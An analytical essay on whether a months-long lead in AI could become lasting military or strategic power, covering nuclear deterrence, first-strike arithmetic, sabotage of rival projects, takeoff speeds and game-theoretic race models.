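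The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, which had no way to counter it. It probably also made American protection more attractive to Western Europe, though American troops and money did that too. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments across Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States responded by flying food and coal into the city. It also sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but those aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs.

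American leaders were also unwilling to use the bomb against the Soviet Union. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed with his colleague Nikita Lalwani by Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, said that these leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive strike, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. A different government might have been more willing to strike, but it would still have had only a small arsenal.

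The United States could have made its nuclear monopoly permanent only by stopping the Soviet programme. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspections, but the Soviet Union refused, which left war as the only remaining option. The Americans also misjudged how much time they had. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

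The United States still had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union after its monopoly ended, with roughly 300 to the Soviets' about five at the end of 1950. Yet American troops were then retreating in Korea from the army of China, which had none.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that both help and hurt the leader. A company can copy a finished model onto all its suitable chips within days, so it doesn't need three years to build up a stock. But Russia and China can both destroy American cities today, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1945.

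### Disarming a nuclear-armed rival

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it met two conditions. It would have to bring a very rapid or sudden leap in military capability, because other states could match or interrupt gradual progress. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence.

Deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. Lalwani listed three ways an attacker could take this ability from a rival: destroy all its weapons at once, cut the links between its leaders and its forces, or build missile defences that stop whatever it fires back.

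Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A single surviving submarine might carry 200 warheads. On land, crews hide mobile launchers in tunnels and under bridges, and move them at night or under cloud.

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and has a 99% chance of success against each. If the chances are independent, it destroys all 110 only about a third of the time. For a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.99% chance against each. In practice, the chances would not be independent. A method that finds one submarine will probably find others of the same type, which makes complete success more likely. But a decoy that works once may work every time.

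How certain the attacker needs to be depends on what it stands to gain and lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a rule for a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V is the value of victory, D is the damage from retaliation, I is the cost of acting and π is the probability that the strike disarms the rival. If I is negligible and a government thinks retaliation would be 100 times as bad as victory would be good, π has to be above 99%. If it thinks retaliation would be only five times as bad, 84% is enough. Governments therefore demand near-certainty because they so fear losing their cities, and a sufficiently reckless one might attack on worse odds.

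The attacker would also have to trust its estimate of π without a full test. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse against the real target. Fearon doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance that all of them would work. Lalwani asked whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and then stake the country on it.

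The defender can add to the uncertainty quite cheaply by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, or choosing its plans by tossing a coin, since no AI can predict the result without seeing the coin. If it stops trusting its missiles, it can deliver bombs another way. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Fearon also mentions smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

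Even an enormous economic lead might not overcome nuclear deterrence. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that outgrew the rest of the world still couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed one. It would have more influence over matters its rival cared less about. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the weaker side can win by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

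### The case that AI could do it

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that nuclear deterrence has held more because defeating it is too expensive than because it is physically impossible. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for the wakes that submarines sometimes leave on the surface, and satellites with lasers would detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow the submarines that the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop any missiles that survived.

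Pimpale also expects missiles to become accurate enough to destroy silos with very small warheads. He estimates that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Missile defence makes the task easier because the attacker no longer has to destroy every target, but the defence would still have to be extremely good. If one submarine survives and launches 200 warheads, a defence that stops 99% of them lets two through.

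Pimpale's cost argument is less secure than his list of technologies. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A tenfold saving would only make the two equal, and he says it becomes rational to build more interceptors when they cost $100,000, a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving would be difficult. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, the direct cost of what they sell makes up 31 to 51% of spending, so if AI made all their research and administration free, their total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Pimpale thinks it could, because some parts cost far more than their materials. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth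 of hardware.

These projects would also be hard to hide, and a rival that saw them being built would have time to respond. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that better analysis of existing intelligence would be much less visible. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. If AI suddenly could find mobile launchers in that material, China might not know that its launchers were vulnerable. This may be the most dangerous scenario, because it needs no new factories and gives the rival little warning. It doesn't solve the problem of submarines, though. Cyberattacks on command networks could also work quickly, but Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the rival's government.

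Superintelligence might also invent something that nobody has thought of. Aschenbrenner claims that its military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Fearon answers that if AI might be able to do anything, nobody can sensibly compare policies. On that assumption, he argues, it would make more sense to destroy every such project than to race, since nobody could trust even their own government with so much power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. That is a fair reason not to rule out a decisive weapon, but it doesn't show how long the weapon would take to build, which a leader only a few months ahead would need to know.

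### Why military gains may come slowly

Electricity changed warfare much more slowly than the nuclear bomb, which is a single device with an obvious use. In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that much of the military benefit of general-purpose technologies such as electricity comes through a more productive civilian economy. A navy could do little with electric motors, searchlights and radio until industry could supply them in quantity and crews could maintain them.

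For AI, this suggests that military strength will depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. *Against racing to AGI* adds that robotics is advancing comparatively slowly, so better AI may not let anyone manufacture these weapons fast enough to dominate in the near future. Katzke and Futerman also conclude from Ding and Dafoe's theory that a state doesn't have to be at the technological frontier to remain militarily competitive. As with civilian adoption, though, advanced AI might shorten the delays, for example by helping to design factories and train technicians.

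Fearon expects similar delays. Someone with a brilliant idea for a drone swarm still has to set up production, and the armed forces then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. He thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which depends as much on politics and organisation as on the AI.

A short lead could still win a limited war. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks better targeting could help China in the first stages of an attack on Taiwan. A country can keep territory it seized during a brief lead long after other armies have caught up. This is a smaller but more plausible way to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting gain, and it doesn't require disarming a nuclear power.

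In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that AI becomes decisive at any particular level. An AI system at level 30 might overwhelm an opponent whose system is at level 15, but not one whose system is at level 29. These levels are only an illustration, but they show how large a lead might be needed. If each level is one doubling of capability and capability doubles every four months, a 15-level lead amounts to five years. For a four-month lead to be worth 15 levels, capability would have to double about every eight days.

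### What rivals do in the meantime

A follower that expects the leader to win has reasons to act before that happens. The easiest response is to steal from the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and can't reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme security may put off talented researchers, and that moving a whole project to one guarded site makes it easier to bomb.

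Katzke and Futerman describe the leader's position as a dilemma. If spies can get into the project, rivals keep pace, but if they can't, rivals may attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. Rivals could limit the attack to cyber or conventional weapons, hoping that the leader would not risk nuclear war over it. Katzke and Futerman think the leader can escape the dilemma only if rivals don't understand what is at stake, the leader hides how far it has got, or rivals think they can still win. They consider secrecy unlikely to work because such a project uses so much energy and so many chips.

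In their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this threat to keep the peace, an arrangement they called *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). Each state would warn the others that it would disable any project aimed at superintelligence, first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Since everyone would expect this, nobody would try to build superintelligence alone.

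*Against racing to AGI* treats the idea as worth studying but probably temporary. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and eventually nobody would need a giant data centre to go beyond the present frontier. As companies improved their defences, sabotage and cyberattacks would stop working, leaving only missiles. The arrangement would also require every government to believe in it and to judge correctly what its rivals were doing. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly thought a dangerous system was being trained there. Karl Mueller discusses a different problem in the RAND collection, which is that it is hard to deter covert sabotage by threatening retaliation if the victim can't tell who was responsible.

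Rivals may be unwilling to attack the leader. Rendall and colleagues note that many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if the leader's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

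How far the follower will go to stop the leader depends largely on whether it believes a lead can be turned into lasting power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premises behind deterring superintelligence projects, the first of which is that China expects to lose its status as a great power, or its Communist government, if only the United States has superintelligence. If Chinese leaders agreed with Fearon, they would have much less reason to risk war over a data centre. American officials who say that the winner of the race wins everything give them more reason to take that risk.

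A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that the same fear will instead make each side rush to launch an unsafe system before the other can. It expects the winner's monopoly to be practically permanent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that the leader in AGI need not fear a second strike. Fearon disputes that premise, since a follower with surviving submarines can strike back whether or not it has AGI. Even if he is right, governments might still rush because they are mistaken about what AGI could do.

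### Time needed and time available

Military projects usually take much longer than a few months. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class nuclear submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. The country also plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028, and even Pimpale doesn't expect the full cost savings before the mid-2030s.

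A four-month lead looks tiny in comparison, but the follower has to build things too. If both sides need two years to turn a new AI capability into a weapon, the leader has the weapon in month 24 and the follower in month 28. The leader is then still alone for four months. In general,

months of sole possession = clock-time lead + follower's building time − leader's building time

| Leader's building time | Follower's building time | Result of a four-month lead |
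|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | Leader alone for 4 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | Follower has the weapon 2 months earlier |
| 6 months | 24 months | Leader alone for 22 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | Leader alone for 4 months |

In the second row, the follower has worse AI but better factories, which could describe China. In the third row, which is the most favourable to the leader, only the leader's AI speeds up construction. This might happen if the follower had too few chips or robots. The last row shows what would happen if the follower's AI brought the same speed-up four months later. Faster construction therefore lengthens the leader's monopoly only to the extent that the follower can't copy it.

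The follower also doesn't need an identical weapon to protect itself. While the leader spends two years building satellites and interceptors, the follower can make decoys, disperse its launchers and put more submarines to sea. Many of these measures need no advanced technology, but new submarines take a long time to build, and Pimpale warns that the follower might eventually pay more for each new silo than the leader pays to defeat it. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI creates new threats faster than rival states can adapt. A very fast takeoff would make dangerous gaps in a state's defenses more likely, but slow bureaucracies could leave such gaps open even if takeoff were slower.

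If the leader can't turn its lead into lasting power fast enough, it can try to slow the follower down. Sabotage that delayed the follower by six months would extend a four-month lead to ten. But such delays are temporary. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, set back Iran's uranium enrichment without ending it. The leader would have to keep finding new ways to sabotage the follower, which could attack the leader's data centres in return. Stopping the follower permanently would require either inspections that it accepted or enough force to overcome its nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States had neither Soviet agreement to inspections nor enough force to stop the Soviet Union, even though the Soviet Union did not yet have a bomb.

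## What racing is worth under different timelines and takeoff speeds

A leader that needs two years to turn a new capability into power gains little from being four months ahead, unless AI speeds up that work for the leader and not for its rival. The size of that advantage depends largely on takeoff speed. Timelines affect who is ahead when takeoff begins and how much of what a government pays for today will still matter by then. Treating "soon" and "fast" as one opinion overlooks the possibility of a slow takeoff that starts soon or a fast one that starts late.

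### Four cases

Suppose human-level AI arrives in either 2028 or 2045, and capability then doubles either every month or every year. The follower is six months behind the leader, roughly the current gap, and its pace of progress changes six months after the leader's does.

| Arrival and takeoff | Capability ratio | Likely leader | Speeding up frontier development | Restricting a rival's chips | Investing in adoption |
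|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, fast | 64 | United States | Largest gain, largest danger | Works if already in place | Mostly too slow |
| 2028, slow | 1.4 | United States at first | Small gain | Useful for several years | Very useful |
| 2045, fast | 64 | Unclear | Small gain now, perhaps large near the time | Hard to sustain | Helps indirectly |
| 2045, slow | 1.4 | Unclear | Almost no gain | Hard to sustain | Very useful |

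**Early and fast.** Race policies fit this case best. The United States would probably lead, since it has the most chips and the best models, and one more month of lead would double the ratio from 64 to 128. Even a ratio of 128 might not let the United States disarm a nuclear power, but it could bring large gains in intelligence, cyber operations and research. A sprint could supply the extra month, though it would probably take the time from safety work. China could not replace missing chips by 2028, so controls already in force would limit how many AI systems it could run. A programme to train engineers in community colleges would come too late. Protecting model weights might matter more than any of these policies, because one theft could undo all the sprint's gains.

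**Early and slow.** A sprint would gain little in this case, although many people who expect AI soon conclude that their country has to sprint. With yearly doublings, three more months of lead would raise the ratio between leader and follower from 1.4 to 1.7. The follower would reach the leader's present level nine months later, before a ministry that takes two years to adopt new software had finished installing it. Early customers and income could make the advantage last longer, which is a reason to deploy AI widely and buy chips but a poor reason to skip a few months of safety tests. Chip controls would help while AI was first earning large sums and China was still building its own chip industry. China might still move ahead by using slightly worse models in more factories.

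**Late and fast.** If takeoff is fast, a lead in 2045 could be as valuable as one in 2028, so doubting that AI will arrive soon is no reason to dismiss the race. The leader is harder to predict, though. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* rates China and the United States about equally likely to be the frontrunner in a world where full automation of AI research comes by the end of 2045.

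A sprint today would do little to change those odds. If it gained three months and followers closed half of the extra lead every two years, only about three hours of it would remain by 2045. Chip factories, trained engineers and secure data centres would probably last longer, but China would have nineteen years to work around chip controls. A sprint just before takeoff might be worth a lot, if the government could recognise that takeoff was about to begin.

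A country that expected to lose its lead by 2045 might also want AI to arrive sooner, while it was still ahead. It would have to bring the date forward by a decade or so, because moving it from 2045 to 2043 would hardly affect who was leading.

**Late and slow.** Being first to build a particular model would matter least here. Forethought expects AI to have been part of the economy for some time by 2045, before AGI arrives, so the country that had used it best would probably start takeoff with more money, chips and skilled workers. That lead could be large and keep growing, but releasing frontier models a few months earlier would have contributed very little to it.

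### Whether an early arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely

The argument for sprinting now depends heavily on the chance that AI arrives early and takeoff is fast. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and so are fast and slow takeoff. If timing and speed are independent, that chance is 25%. If 80% of early arrivals lead to a fast takeoff, it is 40%, and if only 20% do, it is 10%.

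Takeoff might be slower if AGI arrives early, because the world would have fewer chips. If progress depends on a missing idea, chips accumulate until someone finds it, and whoever does can run an enormous number of AI researchers at once. This stock of hardware is called a compute overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that short timelines make a slow and smooth takeoff more likely, and that a ban on large training runs would enlarge the overhang. On this view, time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it can make sense to reach AGI sooner in exchange for a slower takeoff. The essay acknowledges that this is worthwhile only if the slower takeoff improves safety more than having fewer years to prepare reduces it.

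Partly capable AI also brings AGI forward by helping with research. Davidson included this effect in the model behind *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, and it shortened his timelines. If AI becomes useful gradually, it has longer to help, so AGI arrives sooner than if earlier systems were useless. But takeoff in his model starts well before AGI, and slow progress to human level doesn't mean that progress beyond it will be slow.

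Short timelines could instead go with fast takeoff if the two have a common cause. If better algorithms are easy to find, AI will reach human level sooner and improve quickly afterwards, while both stages will take longer if each advance is harder than the last or if electricity and chips run short. Forethought likewise expects takeoff to be slower if full automation of AI research comes in 2045 than if it comes earlier.

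Room to increase spending is another reason to expect a faster takeoff if AGI comes sooner. Davidson's best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Closing this gap takes four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but more than eight if it grows threefold. Companies can raise their spending quickly while it is a small part of the economy, but by 2045 they may already be spending as much as anyone is willing to pay.

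A race can also change the speed of the takeoff it is meant to prepare for. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, extra investment makes takeoff significantly faster if spending has not reached its maximum when takeoff begins, as is likely with short timelines. If it has, investing more in earlier years does not change the top speed of takeoff.

The common-cause argument looks somewhat stronger now. Leading companies already buy most of the chips they can get, so little hardware is idle. But they could move chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, which would have much the same effect as an overhang. A government that expects AI soon should therefore give a fast takeoff more weight than one that expects it late, but should not assume it will happen.

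### What formal race models say

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models how the prize in a race affects the choices of two identical countries, which readers might take to be the United States and China. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing what the other will choose. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*.

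If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. As soon as either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe. A country facing a cautious rival therefore gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating is then worth 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If *c* is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate, although both would do better if neither did. If *B* rises to 7, perhaps because the loser can copy the winner's technology, accelerating is worth only 0.6. Neither country then gains by breaking an agreement to be cautious, but each still wants to accelerate if it expects the other to.

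The value of racing depends on how much better first place is than second. A fast takeoff probably widens that gap, while diffusion of the technology narrows it. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, so their model suits a sudden takeoff better than a gradual one. They also note that learning from the leader might make second place the better position, which would change the structure of the game.

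Timelines matter when the countries choose between caution and racing every round until AGI arrives. In one version, each country is cautious as long as the other is, and a single breach leads both to race from then on. Suppose the countries have the payoffs from the first example, a round lasts a year, and mutual caution earns each country 0.2 a year more than mutual racing. Breaking the agreement earns 2 more than mutual racing, but only for one year. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each year, a country gains 0.4 by breaking the agreement. If the yearly chance is 5%, it loses about 2.8, because it gives up many more years of cooperation. A short timeline can therefore encourage racing even if takeoff is no faster. This holds only if countries can detect a breach and earn more from mutual caution than from mutual racing before AGI arrives.

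In the model, a state gains no safety by being careful once its rival has accelerated, because both already suffer the full loss. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a state that pauses to maximise safety and still wins does so safely. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, in which case both states suffer a loss *C*.

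A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. For two evenly matched states whose chances depend strongly on capability, the model's formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage *W* | Neither breaks a mutual pause if *C* is above | Each pauses even if the other races if *C* is above |
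|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.0 |

When *W* is 1, a mutual pause is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Each state would still need to trust the other unless losing control was almost nine times as bad. A slower takeoff should reduce *W*, which makes a moratorium easier to sustain.

Being ahead also changes the choice, because a state that is likely to win anyway has less reason to take risks. Officials, however, usually cite a lead as a reason to go faster. Suppose *W* is 1 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. The leader would pause, even against a racing follower, once *C* passed about 1.4. The follower would break a mutual pause unless *C* was above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races.

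The model understates the drawbacks of a moratorium. In the model, one state still gets superintelligence after a mutual pause, and neither loses anything by waiting. Both states therefore always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, and only mistrust or the temptation to race while the other pauses can prevent one. A real pause would delay medical and economic benefits, and might not lead to a safe system.

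Neither of these models has a variable for how long takeoff lasts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes one, but its players are three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each puts 5% of its computing power into safety and divides the rest between research and customers. In the main scenario, the companies put half into research, takeoff lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

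Gan then varied the length that takeoff would have at this level of research, and calculated how much research racing companies would choose.

| Takeoff length with half of computing power in research | Share that racing companies choose | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 77% |
| 12 months | 95% | 79% |
| 18 months | 50% | 75% |
| 24 months | 37% | 70% |
| 36 months | 33% | 66% |

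The 95% is the model's maximum. Companies race harder in a short takeoff even though a month's head start is worth the same in every row. Slowing down gives them more time for safety research, but it also exposes them to dangerous systems for longer, and Gan assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. Packing the same total risk into nine months makes each month more dangerous, so getting through takeoff quickly becomes more attractive.

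If a month's head start were worth more in a fast takeoff, as the larger capability ratio suggests, companies would have another reason to hurry. Doubling the head start's value pushes them to 95% even when the standard takeoff lasts 18 months. But if some danger continued after takeoff, rushing through takeoff would protect them less than the model implies.

A rule binding all three companies would stretch the 18-month takeoff to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one company slowed that much, the probability would fall to 57%, so one careful competitor reduces the danger in this model, unlike in RAND's. The benefit depends on the assumed risk. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan presents all these numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

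### When a sprint breaks even

A government deciding whether to sprint doesn't know how fast takeoff will be. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasts for the time between automating AI programming and surpassing human scientists in every field have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how this uncertainty affects the choice. Suppose a sprint raises a country's chance of finishing first by 10 percentage points. Finishing first instead of second is worth 100 if takeoff is fast and 10 if it is slow. The sprint also adds 2 percentage points to the risk of an accident that would cost the country 200. If *q* is the chance of a fast takeoff, then

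expected gain = 0.1 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 1 + 9q

expected cost = 0.02 × 200 = 4

The sprint breaks even when *q* is one-third. If takeoff is certain to be slow, the country gives up 4 to gain 1, no matter how soon AI arrives. Adjusting even one number at a time changes the break-even chance a lot.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of a fast takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Sprint adds 1 point of accident risk | 11% |
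| Sprint adds 3 points of accident risk | 56% |
| An accident costs 500 | 100% |
| Sprint raises the chance of finishing first by only 5 points | 78% |
| Finishing first is worth 50 in a fast takeoff | 75% |
| Finishing first is worth 30 in a slow takeoff | 14% |

If this government accepted Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, it would be indifferent between sprinting and not sprinting, although he defined "fast" by economic growth and not by the value of a lead. Two governments that accepted his estimate could still make opposite choices if one expected a sprint to add 1 percentage point of risk and the other expected it to add 3.

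The example is probably biased towards sprinting, because it assumes that a sprint adds the same risk at either speed. A fast takeoff leaves less time to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a sprint adds 1 point of risk in a slow takeoff and 5 in a fast one. The expected loss is then 2 + 8*q*, and the sprint breaks even only if a fast takeoff is certain. A higher chance of a fast takeoff still strengthens the case for sprinting, but only slightly, because the extra danger offsets nearly all of the extra gain.

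The arrival date matters because it changes the 10-point increase in the chance of finishing first. If AI is due in 2045 and a sprint today raises that chance by 1 point, the expected gain can't exceed 1, even in a fast takeoff. Sprinting with today's weaker systems might also add less accident risk, but the sprint would be worthwhile only if it added no more than half a point.

### Racing as insurance

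Someone can think a fast takeoff unlikely and still want to sprint if the stakes are high enough. If a rival's decisive lead would mean permanent subjugation, the difference in value between first and second place in a fast takeoff might be 1,000 instead of 100. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even chance of a fast takeoff falls to 3%, so a government could have reason to sprint without being confident in Bostrom's argument.

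But this result raises the stakes of losing to a rival while leaving the harm from an accident at 200. People who fear permanent subjugation would presumably also consider permanent loss of control to an AI a disaster. If that harm is set at 2,000, twice the harm of losing the race, the break-even chance goes back up to 39%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could follow the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The insurance argument works for someone who agrees with the slogan. For others, small chances of enormous losses count both for and against racing.

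Home insurance also doesn't make fires more likely, whereas Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could increase the danger of being overtaken, of war and of losing control of AI. They think China isn't clearly racing towards superintelligence now but might feel compelled to if it believed the United States was. If China answered a sprint with its own, the 10-point advantage could disappear while the accident risk remained, and China's sprint would add to that risk. A sprint might also provoke an attack before the leader finished. In the original example, adding half a percentage point to the risk of a war with a loss of 400 raises the break-even chance from 33% to 56%.

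Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" is another kind of insurance, because it leaves time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes Washington would want to use the lead that way and that China would not go to war first. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. The first assumption looks doubtful while Trump cites America's lead as a reason not to slow down. If a government takes risks to build a lead but never uses it for safety work, the lead gives it no protection from accidents.

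Some precautions against a fast takeoff add much less risk than sprinting. Better protection of model weights makes a lead harder to steal, and chip controls can widen it without requiring American companies to cut safety work. If controls raised the chance of finishing first by the same 10 points, they would be worth 1 + 9*q* before counting lost sales and China's extra effort to make its own chips. The controls could still provoke China if it saw them as an attempt to make it lose. Unlike a sprint, making nuclear forces harder to find or disable would help a country even if it came second.
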